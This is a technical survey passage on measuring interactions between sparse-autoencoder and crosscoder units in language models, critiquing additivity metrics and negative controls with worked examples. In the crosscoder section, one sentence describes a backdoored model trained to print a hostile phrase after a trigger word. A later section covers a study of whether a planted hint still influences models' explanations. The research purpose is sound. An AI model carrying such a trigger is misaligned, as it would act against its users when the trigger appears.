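An SAE represents a network's activations as a sum of contributions from its units. A unit that fires with strength z contributes z times its own fixed direction. To ablate the unit, one subtracts this contribution from the activations and runs the rest of the network.

The two-by-two contrast then works as it does for input features, but the result is harder to interpret. Each unit is an estimate that depends on the dictionary size and the training run. A second SAE trained on the same activations may divide the same concepts differently, so an interaction between two units in the first SAE may have no counterpart in the second. Units also tend to fire together, and if two of them almost always do, removing only one creates an activation that the network rarely encounters.

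The sum of an SAE's units also leaves an error. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained an SAE with 50,000 units that explained 86.4% of the variance in one layer of a language model. If the remaining 13.6% carries part of a concept, ablating the concept's unit does not remove that part.

Finally, nobody knows which units interact. Contrasts of exactly zero are also unlikely, because language models rescale their activations to a standard length before most steps. Suppose an activation is the sum of a fixed part of length 3, a contribution of length 1 from unit A and one of length 2 from unit B, all at right angles. The network rescales the sum to length 1, and the output is the amount in A's direction. It equals 1/√10 (0.32) with only A, 1/√14 (0.27) with both units, and 0 without A. The contrast is about −0.05, although B only makes the activation longer.

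Internal components do interact. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the example of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Several heads can do the same job, and some backup heads take over only when the main ones fail. If either of two heads is enough for an output of 1, ablating one changes nothing and ablating both lowers the output by 1. As a quick check, MacLeod and colleagues suggest comparing the effect of ablating a whole group with the sum of the effects of ablating each member alone. A difference shows that some members interact, but not which ones. If the two are equal, the members may not interact, or their interactions may cancel.

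### SAE Additivity Residuals

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, extend this check from one group to many random subsets. For each prompt, they take the 16 units that fire most strongly at one layer and one word position, and keep or remove each unit independently with equal probability. They leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the SAE's error, so keeping all 16 units reproduces the original activation exactly. They then run the rest of the model and record one number, such as how much higher the model scores the correct form of a verb than the wrong one.

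An additive model predicts this number from a constant plus one effect for each unit that remains. The first-order SAE Additivity Residual (SAR₁) is the share of the number's variance, across random subsets of units, that the best additive model doesn't explain. SAR₂ is the share still unexplained after adding a term for every pair of units, and SARᵣ is the share still unexplained with terms for groups of up to r units.

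Because the units stay or go independently, the residual is made up entirely of interactions. If each unit stays with probability p,

SARᵣ = (sum over groups B with more than r units of [p(1 − p)]^|B| × (average contrast of B)²) / V,

where |B| is the number of units in the group and V is the total variance. For a pair, the average contrast is I, averaged over all ways of keeping or removing the other units.

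If we study only two units, the earlier outputs of 10, 14, 13 and 20 give I = 3. At p = 1/2, the numerator is 3²/16, or 0.56, and the variance of the four outputs is 13.2. SAR₁ is therefore 0.043, so the additive model explains about 96% of the variance. Like H², SAR₁ is a share of the total, so it falls when the main effects grow and the interaction stays the same. For the full set of units, SAR₁ combines all 120 pairs and every larger group, so a claim about one pair needs a separate test.

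Ma and colleagues applied the measure to three language models and six behaviours, such as copying a name or comparing two numbers. With 1,000 prompts in each of these 18 settings, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so additive models explained between 92% and 98.5% of the variance. The result depends on the size of the change and the number of units selected. When they removed only half of each contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight of the nine settings they tried, as expected of a smooth function, which is closer to linear over short distances. On the number comparison in a smaller model, SAR₁ rose from 0.046 with six units to 0.087 with 20.

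A good reconstruction does not guarantee additive effects. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs for the same layer and counted how often the additive model got the direction of a combined change wrong. Across prompts, the frequency of these mistakes correlated at 0.27 to 0.43 with SAR₁, but only at −0.11 to −0.01 with the SAE's reconstruction error. Some correlation with SAR₁ is inevitable because both measure errors of the same additive model on the same subsets.

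#### Interaction-free checks

Ma and colleagues tested their estimate of SAR₁ on cases without interactions. On artificial additive data, the estimate was about 10⁻¹¹. When they planted pairwise interactions that made up 10%, 30% and 50% of the variance, the estimate matched those values. They also replaced the behaviour with a linear function of the altered activation, for which SAR₁ must be zero. In 11 such controls on the three language models, the median estimate was at most about 10⁻¹³.

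These controls rule out errors in the software. They help little in interpreting a SAR₁ of 0.03, because the linear function bypasses all the later layers. The models' outputs contain no random noise, so any nonlinearity in the later computation, including the rescaling in the example with A and B, makes SAR₁ positive. It was positive in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour in the study. A test of whether SAR₁ differs from zero will therefore almost always find that it does.

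### The comparison with rotated units

A more informative comparison asks whether SAE units interact less than other ways of dividing the same activation. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them, using random rotations that preserve the total. With three contributions a, b and c, one such rotation gives the pieces

−a/3 + 2b/3 + 2c/3, 2a/3 − b/3 + 2c/3 and 2a/3 + 2b/3 − c/3.

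The pieces add up to a + b + c and span the same space as a, b and c. The later layers are unchanged, and keeping all or none of the pieces gives the same activation as before, so only the partial combinations differ.

The table shows the median SAR₁ in percent, first for the SAE units and then for the rotated pieces. Each setting has 100 prompts, with eight rotations per prompt.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
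|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 4.1 / 8.3 | 2.3 / 5.8 | 5.9 / 16.6 |
| Verb agreement | 3.3 / 7.6 | 2.2 / 12.0 | 1.9 / 7.0 |
| Choice of pronoun | 3.9 / 8.1 | 2.4 / 14.1 | 10.9 / 14.9 |
| Recalling a fact | 5.6 / 9.4 | 5.5 / 13.3 | 8.0 / 13.8 |
| Naming the indirect object | 2.1 / 2.4 | 1.6 / 3.8 | 4.9 / 7.9 |
| Comparing two numbers | 2.2 / 3.2 | 6.5 / 6.6 | 6.3 / 17.8 |

The SAE units have a lower SAR₁ than the rotated pieces in all 18 settings, although in Mistral's number comparison their value is below that of the typical rotation on only 54% of prompts. The later layers are therefore not so nearly linear that any division of the activation would look equally additive. SAR₁ is usually lower in later layers, but it falls for the rotated pieces too, so part of the decline occurs because less computation remains after those layers.

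However, some of the gap may come from the network's response to unusual states that the rotated pieces create. Removing SAE units leaves each unit at either zero or its full strength. A subset of rotated pieces mixes the units, and by a rough calculation about a third of the units end up with a negative strength or more than their full strength. The average activation and its spread are the same in both cases, but the rotated version contains combinations that the SAE's encoder could never produce.

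Rotation also does not create an additive null. The rotated pieces interact, usually more than the units do, so they cannot show how large a score would be without interactions. They support Ma and colleagues' claim that SAE units are comparatively additive, but they give no threshold above which a pair of units can count as interacting.

### What pair terms add

To estimate the residuals, Ma and colleagues sampled 384 subsets per prompt, fitted the models to 256 and tested the predictions on the other 128. Adding pair terms raised rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, in all 18 settings, from 0.978 to 0.996 on average. When they used each model to choose the best test subset, adding pair terms reduced the average shortfall from 2.7% to 0.5% of the output's range.

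A pairwise model has 137 coefficients, while an additive one has 17. To check whether any extra terms would help as much, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen terms for groups of three. The pairwise model predicted the order of the test subsets better than the typical replacement in all 18 settings. This result and the use of separate test subsets each rule out the larger number of coefficients as the cause of the improvement. Neither check includes a case where the pairs do not interact.

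The extra coefficients inflate the estimate of SAR₂. Under a standard approximation for least squares, fitting d coefficients to n subsets multiplies the error on new subsets by about 1 + d/(n − d − 1). For the pairwise model, this factor is 7.2 with 160 subsets and 2.2 with 256. The average estimates of SAR₂ were 0.031 and 0.009, and dividing each by its factor gives about 0.0042. More than half of the reported value at 256 subsets is therefore probably fitting error, and Ma and colleagues warn against treating that value as precise. For the additive model, the factor is only 1.07, so the estimates of SAR₁ are much closer to the true values.

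#### Combined steering directions

Researchers also add SAE directions to a model's activations to steer its behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and tried 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations. For each combination, they measured Llama's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. They fitted the models to half the combinations and tested them on the other half.

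| Model | Residual | Rank fidelity | Ordering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.6424 | 0.5874 | 0.1444 |
| Pairwise | 0.3891 | 0.7790 | 0.0606 |

The ordering error measures how often a model ranks two combinations in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose outputs differ greatly. Ma and colleagues prove that this error cannot exceed SAR₁ for the best additive model. Here the effects of the single directions predict their joint effect poorly, unlike in the 18 settings above.

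The output scale may explain part of this. An answer counts as correct only if its score is the highest. Suppose the correct answer trails by 1 point, and each of two directions raises its score by 0.6. Either direction alone leaves the answer wrong, but both together make it right, so the contrast is 1 in accuracy and 0 in the scores. Rounding has the same effect in the questionnaire data.

The gain also varied by subject. Rank fidelity rose by 0.40 in chemistry but fell in four subjects, with the largest drop in law, from 0.51 to 0.42. With only 100 questions per subject, accuracy moves in steps of one percentage point. If pair terms explained nothing, including them should raise the residual on new combinations by about 32%, according to the approximation above. In law the residual rose by 21%, so the directions may still have pairwise interactions there.

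### One dominant unit per neuron

A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of units. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives an interaction metric from the idea of a compact proof, which would guarantee a limit on a model's loss with less computation than running the model on every example. The proof would save computation by treating each neuron as if it responded to only one unit, and the metric measures the resulting error.

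Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(b + c₁ + c₂ + …), where b is its bias and each c is the input it receives from one unit, meaning the unit's strength times its weight to the neuron. Call the unit with the largest absolute input dominant, and let its input be c₁. Keeping only this unit gives ReLU(b + c₁), so the error is

ReLU(b + c₁ + c₂ + …) − ReLU(b + c₁).

ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so the error is at most |c₂| + |c₃| + …. Each term in this sum belongs to one non-dominant unit. For a dominant unit i and another unit j, the metric is

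I(i, j) = |cⱼ| × (size of the neuron's output weights) / (average size of the layer's activations).

The two factors on the right convert the neuron's input into an effect on the layer's output and make layers comparable. Unit i affects the formula only by determining which unit is dominant. The formula also no longer depends on the bias or the shape of the ReLU.

If the neuron acted linearly on its inputs, the metric would stay the same. In the table, unit A sends an input of 4, unit B sends an input of 3, and both conversion factors are 1.

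| Neuron | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Contrast | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, bias 10 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| ReLU, bias 10 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| ReLU, bias −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the first two rows, the metric equals the main effect of B. Leaving B out of the proof causes an error of 3, but an additive approximation that included both units would have no error. NID has the same weakness with ReLU(x1 + x2 + 10), because it also scores whether two features reach the same neuron.

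The metric is still useful as an upper limit. Adding B changes the neuron's output by 0 to 3, whether or not A is present, so the contrast cannot exceed 3. A small value therefore rules out a large interaction at that neuron, but the metric cannot establish that there is one, even when its value is large.

An extended version in the same paper treats the two largest inputs exactly. It scores them as ReLU(c₁ + c₂) − ReLU(c₁) − ReLU(c₂), which is zero for inputs of 4 and 3. But this formula omits the bias, so it also gives zero for the neuron in the last row, where the contrast is 3.

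#### The interaction penalty

The paper also penalizes the average input from non-dominant units by adding it, multiplied by a strength λ, to the crosscoder's training loss. The experiments use a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. Without the penalty, the dominant unit supplies 30% of a neuron's total absolute input on average. The penalty raises this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, or to 92% with a 25% higher reconstruction loss.

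To test whether the dominant units are enough to preserve the language model's predictions, the researchers removed all other units at each neuron and measured the recovered loss. Recovered loss is 1 if the model predicts as well as the original and 0 if it does no better than with the layer's neurons switched off. In the second layer, with a penalty of λ = 200, the dominant units alone kept 63% of the full reconstruction's recovered loss, compared with 10% for a crosscoder without the penalty. The dominant unit can differ for every neuron and every word, so many units are still active in total. A much stronger penalty of λ = 1,000 halved the full reconstruction's recovered loss.

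The main comparisons are with the unpenalized crosscoder and with removing a random unit or the second-largest unit instead of the dominant one. They show that the penalty moves computation onto the dominant unit and that an arbitrary unit would not serve as well. But the penalty would concentrate the inputs of a linear neuron in the same way, so the comparisons do not show that interactions became smaller.

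*Interactions between crosscoder features* comes closer with a check that uses Shapley-Taylor indices. It computes the indices for each neuron relative to the neuron's output with no active units, so a linear neuron would have pair scores of zero. The penalty shifted the scores from pairs to single units. Part of this shift follows from the arithmetic above, since shrinking the smaller input also lowers the limit on the contrast.

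The paper includes a small transformer trained on modular addition, whose neurons are each known to combine at least a sine and a cosine. Forcing the dominant unit's share above 60% made the reconstruction much worse, as one would expect if both signals are necessary. This serves as a positive control, but the result would be the same if a neuron merely added the two signals. The paper does not appear to test the metric on a network without interactions.

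This affects how to interpret the highest-scoring pairs. In the crosscoder with λ = 1,000, the top pair is a unit for "liked" and one for "loved". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.90, so the units send similar inputs to the same neurons whether or not they interact. The paper also describes a model trained to print a hostile phrase after a trigger word, in which scores were higher on the trigger than on most other words. Units that simply fire more strongly on the trigger would raise the metric in the same way.

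### Products of units in the decoder

SAR and the crosscoder metric concern what a network does with its units in later steps. Another approach is to examine whether the activation itself is more than the sum of its units. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mention of Starbucks. An ordinary SAE can represent it with a dedicated unit or with separate units for stars and coffee, but the separate units would look the same if the text mentioned a star and a coffee.

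PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds products to the decoder:

reconstruction = constant + single-unit terms + λ₂ × pair terms + λ₃ × triple terms.

If units i and j fire with strengths zᵢ and zⱼ, their pair term is zᵢzⱼ times a direction specific to that pair. With 16,384 units there are about 134 million pairs, too many for each to have its own freely learned direction, so the GPT-2 version gives each unit 64 learned numbers for its pair terms. The decoder multiplies each active unit's numbers by that unit's strength, adds the results across units, squares the 64 sums and converts the squares into a direction.

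Squaring a sum multiplies the units' contributions together. If two units contribute 2 and 3 to one of the sums, the square is (2 + 3)² = 4 + 9 + 12. The 12 comes from the pair, but the 4 and the 9 are curved main effects, since each depends on only one unit. An improvement from the squared terms may therefore not be due to interactions.

A product term can also improve reconstruction when the activation is a plain sum. Suppose the encoder correctly reports a strength of 1 when either of two concepts is present alone, but only 0.8 for each when both are present. A linear decoder then reconstructs 80% of the sum, and a product term can supply the missing 20%, so the decoder's interaction only corrects the encoder's error.

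#### The check against co-occurrence

Koromilas and colleagues tested whether the pair terms merely record which units often fire together. They defined a pair's interaction strength as the length of the direction it adds when both units fire with strength 1, and counted how often both units were active in a million texts. The correlation between strength and count was 0.06. In an ordinary SAE, the covariance of two units had a correlation of 0.82 with the count.

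The near-zero correlation rules out frequency as the main determinant of the learned strengths, but it does not show that the strengths are meaningful, because a decoder with random pair directions should also have a correlation near zero. The 0.82 is also unsurprising, since covariance itself measures firing together.

An ordinary SAE is a PolySAE with λ₂ = λ₃ = 0, which makes it the natural additive baseline. Koromilas and colleagues compared the two in 12 combinations of language model and SAE type. PolySAE's reconstruction error was lower in three, equal in two and higher in seven, mostly by small amounts. The products therefore did not generally explain more of the activations. PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE on classification, where a single unit has to identify a topic or a language. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about eight points higher.

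The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 70,000 pairs with non-negligible strength by how well the combination fits the meanings of the two units. About 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. Language models can find a connection between many pairs of concepts, so this share should be compared with the share for weakly interacting pairs.

They also steered GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts. Adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil", for instance, made it complete a sentence about a disputed pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE's directions favoured the target word more than an ordinary SAE's did for 21 of the 27 concepts. But for each concept they added only the two single-unit directions and left out the pair's own direction. The test therefore shows that PolySAE learned useful single units, but provides little evidence about the pair terms. None of these comparisons uses activations known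 to be additive.

### Predicting what the SAE missed

Claflin also uses products, but to predict the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. The predictor is a factorization machine, a model with a linear part and a part for products. The product part squares the sum of the contributions, subtracts the sum of their squares, and halves the result. For contributions of 2 and 3, this gives (25 − 13)/2 = 6, which is their product. Subtracting the squares removes the curved main effects, which remain in PolySAE. A small network then processes the products.

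The predictor reduced the error of an SAE limited to its 250 strongest units by 23%. The linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction and the product terms 4.5%. Most of the corrected error was therefore additive in the same units, and without the linear part, some of it might have been mistaken for interactions.

Claflin then trained the SAE and the predictor together and measured how much the language model's predictions changed when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. The linear part alone reduced this change by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, so adding the products to the linear part gained only one percentage point. The linear part is therefore a useful additive baseline, and interactions explain little beyond it.

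The most direct evidence for an interaction comes from a second SAE that Claflin trained on the predictor's internal activations. Among its 7,500 units, one responded most strongly to differences in formality and emotion between texts. Fixing this unit at various strengths changed the scores of four groups of words: formal and emotional, formal and neutral, casual and emotional, and casual and neutral. The effects of formality and emotion on these changes were not additive (p = 0.027), but the p-value does not account for the unit having been chosen from thousands.

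It is also unclear whether the result concerns an interaction between units. Even in a linear model, a single change to the activations can affect four groups of words in any pattern. If it raises the scores of casual emotional words by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the contrast across the groups is 1, even though only one unit has changed. A test for an interaction would have to switch the units for formality and emotion on and off in all four combinations and measure the same output each time.

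Claflin ran two controls. Fixing a unit that did not respond to formality or emotion had no systematic effect, which rules out that fixing just any unit produces the pattern. Changing only the linear part of the predictor produced no interaction. This is the closest the study comes to an interaction-free case, since the linear part contains no products. But the language model that receives the correction is still nonlinear, and one negative result is not enough to estimate how often the test finds an interaction where there is none.

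## Negative controls for claims about combined internal features

Training a new language model on additive data for every claim about two SAE units would take too much compute. Researchers instead deliberately break one part of the analysis, such as the network's weights or the SAE's directions, and rerun the rest. Even this is uncommon. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten well-known papers on the inner workings of networks and found none with a full test that could have falsified its causal claims, although three had a partial one. They picked the ten papers themselves, so the count does not describe the whole field.

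Most of the existing controls concern single units or directions, and each removes something other than the interaction.

### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of tests found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for neural networks, which runs the complete analysis on many networks with the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. The rank of the trained network's result among the random networks' results gives the p-value.

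The paper tries this on probes, which are simple models that read a property of the text from a layer's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT recognised the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomly initialized copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the random copies. Random layers pass on much of the information in the words, so a probe can succeed even when the layers have learned nothing.

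A third experiment, on Pythia-160M, kept the trained word embeddings and randomized only the layers after them. Probes that predicted the coordinates of places from their names explained about 45% of the variance using the embeddings alone and about 38% using the last random layer. Probes on the final layers of the trained model did significantly better. This control tests the effect of training the later layers, rather than the effect of training the whole model.

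A random network can contain real feature interactions, so it isn't a zero-interaction baseline. For example, one of its units might compute ReLU(0.8A + 0.7B − 1), where A and B are 0 or 1. The unit outputs 0.5 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the interaction contrast is 0.5. Comparing a trained network with random ones tests whether its interaction depends on training. A trained network with the same contrast of 0.5 would fail this test even though its features interact.

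Comparison with an untrained model can also be too easy a test. An untrained language model gives nearly the same probability to every word, so ablations barely change its output. A trained model has much larger main effects, which can produce larger contrasts even for an ordinary pair of features. The untrained model then has the same weakness as a shuffle null.

A network with random weights has no counterpart to a particular pair of SAE units from the trained network, because an SAE trained on its activations learns different units. Researchers can therefore compare only summaries across the two networks, such as the average or largest contrast. A readable label also doesn't show that a unit depends on training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites earlier work in which SAEs found seemingly interpretable units in random transformers.

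### Random and shuffled dictionaries

Another control keeps the trained network but replaces the SAE's learned dictionary with a random one. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAE units to match entries between databases, such as "trainstation" in one and "RailwayStation" in another. Their random dictionary, which had the same number of units and the same sparsity as the SAE, did worse than the network's raw activations on every task.

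How much worse the random dictionary did than the SAE depended on the task. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct match always comes first. For mathematical statements in two very different notations, the random dictionary scored 0.35 and the SAE 0.90. For the two databases in the example, the random dictionary scored 0.90 and the SAE 0.98. A score of 0.90 on the database task would therefore be almost no evidence that the learned units matter.

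Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used random dictionaries to study ablations in image networks. Li ablated a unit in one SAE, then ablated the most similar unit in a second SAE trained from another random seed. A pair of units passed if the squared difference between the two resulting changes in the network's output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first ablation's change.

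In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of the matched pairs passed. When the second SAE's directions were frozen at their random starting values, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled which units were matched, none of 4,608 pairs passed. These controls rule out the explanation that pairs passed because any two ablations would change the output in the same way.

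Li also checked that the test could succeed. All 640 pairs passed in copies of an SAE that rescaled the units without changing their contributions, but none passed in copies that kept every direction and paired it with another unit's rule for when to fire.

The controls do not resolve the harder cases. The SAEs with random directions had two to five times as many active units as the trained ones, so they differed in more than their directions. An unrelated unit is also easy to distinguish from a good match. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their directions and firing rules were similar.

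A claim about a pair of units carries over to a second SAE only if both units have a working match there. If units matched independently, both would match in 49% of pairs at a pass rate of 70%, but in only 1.4% at a pass rate of 12%. Random dictionaries don't provide pairs without interactions, because random units can interact, as the rotated units did in the study by Ma and colleagues.

### Random directions of equal size

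A large enough edit in any direction can disrupt a network. To check that an effect isn't due to size alone, researchers compare the edit along learned directions with random edits of the same size.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested three units of an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B, separately and together. The units were labelled as concerning philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting 500 times any one unit's direction from the activations did not impair the model on everyday tasks. When all three were subtracted at once, the model sometimes wrote recipes and tyre-changing instructions with the usual layout but meaningless codes in place of the content. They conclude that each unit can substitute for the others, but that the model needs at least one.

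The joint edit is also larger, at about 955, because the sum of the three directions has a length of 1.91. The table compares it with other edits of about that size.

| Edit | Outputs with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| The three units together | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy unit alone | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three units | 0 of 360 |

The random directions show that size alone does not explain the codes. Each random direction had 48 outputs and would need codes in at least five of them to match the rate of the three units. Only six outputs across all the random directions had codes, so at most one direction can have matched that rate, and the p-value is at most 2/51, or about 0.04.

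The five other sets are the more relevant control because they consist of learned units. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose units that were active on everyday tasks and matched the angles between their directions and the length of their sum. But the claim is about one set compared with others, so five controls cannot give a p-value below 1/6, no matter how many outputs each has.

The control sets also damaged the output, often more than the original set of three did, but in a different way. A standard check for very short or repetitive output flagged 8% to 54% of the control sets' outputs, compared with 4% of the original set's. The detector for placeholder codes looks for codes like those the original set produced, so it may favour that set.

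Random directions also have effects. They reduced the variety of words to about 65% of normal, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do not treat them as an inert condition. But they mostly left the task intact. In a smaller trial, 31 of 40 recipes still had a normal structure and mentioned tomatoes or olive oil. Two directions with such small main effects on the task will usually have a small contrast too, which makes them a poor null for two units with large main effects.

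An interaction claim about three units would also require the outputs for all eight combinations of edited and unedited units. Even with all eight, a count of broken outputs could show an interaction when the underlying damage is only additive, just as rounding can create an apparent interaction in questionnaire answers.

### Shuffled labels

Researchers often find a direction by fitting it to labels, such as whether a text is formal. The fit returns a direction even if the labels are meaningless, so in the shuffled-label control, researchers shuffle the labels, repeat the fit, and apply the same ablation to the resulting direction.

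Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied how language models explain their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this hint raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to explain their answers, and Eftekharizadeh asked whether the hint still influenced them internally as they did so.

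The method fits a direction that encodes which option the hint named, erases it from the activations at the end of the original question, and measures the change in the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation. In Llama-3.2-3B, this moved the prediction 0.28% as far as changing the hint itself did. The effect was clearly larger than that of random directions drawn to match the spread of the activations, but directions fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it, which the random directions alone would not have revealed.

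The result does not show that the model ignores the hint. Shuffling the labels scrambles which option each hint named, but the fit still uses differences between runs with different hints, so its direction may respond to hints in general. Shuffling also changes which options the fit compares. Eftekharizadeh accepts a claim only if the shuffled direction reproduces less than 50% of the effect, with the whole confidence interval below that limit, and otherwise calls the claim "not established".

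One result in a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met this criterion. Here Eftekharizadeh replaced the activation's component along each direction with its value under a different hint. But the edits along the fitted direction were about three times as large as those along the shuffled directions and about twelve times as large as those along the random ones. All the directions had the same length, but an activation can have a component of 6 along one direction and 2 along another, so erasing or replacing these components changes it by different amounts. One therefore has to measure the size of the edits directly.

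Shuffling the labels tests how a researcher selected a pair of units. Suppose the researcher picked one unit for its relation to formality and another for its relation to emotion. Shuffling both sets of labels and repeating the selection yields units that match the shuffled labels only by chance. These units usually affect the studied output less than the original pair does, so their contrasts form a null distribution that is too narrow.

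### Knockoffs for SAE units

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to the 512 most active units of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using sentiment labels for 4,096 sentences from film reviews. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 units. The threshold rule allows at most 11 units whose knockoff copy outperformed the original by at least the margin required for selection, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth such unit would raise the ratio above 0.1.

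If the copies are valid, this rules out that the list consists mainly of chance correlations. But Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution. An SAE unit is never negative and often exactly zero, whereas a normal copy is almost never exactly zero. One of the ten strongest units fired on only 5% of the sentences. Swapping such a unit with its copy would be easy to detect, and knockoffs work only if swaps are undetectable, so the actual error rate could differ from 10%. One could measure it by generating artificial labels from a few of the real units and counting how many of the others the method selects.

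Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the units carry no signal about sentiment. That does not follow, because the test may have missed weak signals. Even a correctly selected unit only carries information about the label, and the language model may never use that information.

The study tests units one at a time. Knockoffs applied to pairs would have the gap described for DIAMOND, because no pair that contains a knockoff copy has two main effects.

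### A control for one pair

None of these controls keeps a pair's main effects and removes only its interaction. It is unclear whether anyone has applied such an additive null directly to SAE units or circuits. One substitute is to compare the pair with other pairs that have similar main effects. Each step follows principles that researchers have tested on other problems, but the full procedure is a proposal, and its error rates on real networks are unknown.

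Let E be the change in the output when one ablates the units in brackets. The score is the joint effect minus the two single effects:

I = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B).

This is the two-by-two contrast in another form.

The control pairs come from the same SAE, and one computes their scores on the same inputs. They should match the claimed pair in four respects:

- Single effects. Strong ablations tend to produce larger contrasts than weak ones, even if nothing links the two units.
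- Activation frequency. A unit that rarely fires has an effect on few inputs, so its average effect is noisier.
- Co-activation. The contrast is exactly zero on any input where only one of the units fires. If it is 3 wherever both fire, its average over all inputs is 0.3 for a pair that fires together 10% of the time and 0.03 for one that does so 1% of the time.
- Edit size. Two contributions of length 3 add up to a length of 4.2 if they are at right angles, but to 5.8 if their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9.

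Suppose the output is the difference between a model's scores for the correct and incorrect forms of a verb. Ablating A lowers it by 2.0, ablating B by 1.5, and ablating both by 5.0, so the contrast is I = −5.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 = −1.5. Among 999 matched control pairs, 24 have an absolute contrast of at least 1.5, so the p-value is (24 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.025.

If 999 pairs were picked at random, the result could look much stronger. Most units hardly affect the choice of a verb form, so perhaps none of these pairs would reach 1.5, and the p-value would be 0.001. The difference between 0.001 and 0.025 would come entirely from the main effects.

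The p-value tests only whether the claimed pair interacts unusually strongly for a pair of its kind, whereas an additive null would test whether the pair interacts at all. Almost all of the control pairs probably interact to some degree, since Ma and colleagues found interactions in every combination of model, layer and behaviour they tried. A large p-value therefore does not mean that the claimed pair's interaction is zero.

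The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the pair for its contrast, and that the controls are reasonably independent. 46 units can form 1,035 pairs, but one unusual unit then affects 45 of them. Using each unit only once is better, but requires 1,998 units for 999 pairs. If the SAE has too few strong units for that, 99 well-matched pairs are more useful than 999 poorly matched ones, although the p-value then cannot fall below 0.01.

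One can check the matching by treating each control pair as if it were the claimed one and ranking it among its own matches. About 5% of the control pairs should get a p-value of 0.05 or less. This should also hold among the pairs with the strongest main effects. If 15% of those get a p-value that low, the matching is too loose.

### How saturation creates interactions

As with the binary labels earlier, effects that add up on the log-odds scale can interact on the probability scale. With ablations, this usually happens because of saturation. When a probability is close to 1, a small change in log-odds barely changes it, so only strong ablations lower it much.

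In the table, a model starts with log-odds of 6 for the correct answer, or a probability of 0.9975. Ablating either unit lowers the log-odds by the amount in the first column, and ablating both lowers them by twice that amount, so the contrast on the log-odds scale is zero in every row.

| Drop in log-odds per unit | Probability, one ablated | Probability, both ablated | Contrast in probability |
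|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.997 | 0.996 | −0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.982 | −0.007 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.881 | −0.086 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.500 | −0.408 |

The main effects differ by a factor of ten between the first and last rows, but the contrasts differ by a factor of more than a thousand. If the claimed pair is in the last row and the controls are in the first, the pair seems to have a very large interaction. Controls with equally strong effects on the log-odds would also score about −0.41, so the pair would look ordinary.

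Controls have to match the single effects on both the probability scale and the log-odds scale. In the last row, each ablation lowers the probability by 0.045. A pair whose ablations each lower the log-odds by 0.18 has the same single effects on probability if the model starts at a probability of 0.5, but its contrast is only 0.0007.

The model's starting log-odds also determine the sign of the contrast. If they start at 0 and each ablation lowers them by 3, the probabilities are 0.500, 0.047, 0.047 and 0.002, and the contrast is +0.41. So the same two units can seem to back each other up on easy questions and to depend on each other on hard ones. Using the same inputs for the claimed pair and the controls removes much of this difference.

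It is usually better to compute the contrast directly on the log-odds or on a difference between two of the model's raw scores. Matching is still necessary because the network can also saturate internally. In the earlier example, the rescaling of activations produced a contrast of −0.05 before any conversion to probabilities.

### When the pair won a search

Researchers often compute the contrast for many pairs and report the largest. With 200 units, there are 19,900 pairs, and about 20 of them will get a p-value of 0.001 or less by chance even if none is unusual for its kind. The pair with the largest contrast will therefore almost always seem significant when compared only with its own 999 controls.

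The analyst has to repeat the whole search to build the null. They draw another 200 units, each matched to one of the originals, compute the contrasts for all 19,900 pairs, and standardize each contrast by the mean and standard deviation for pairs with similar main effects and co-activation. They then keep only the largest standardized contrast from this control set.

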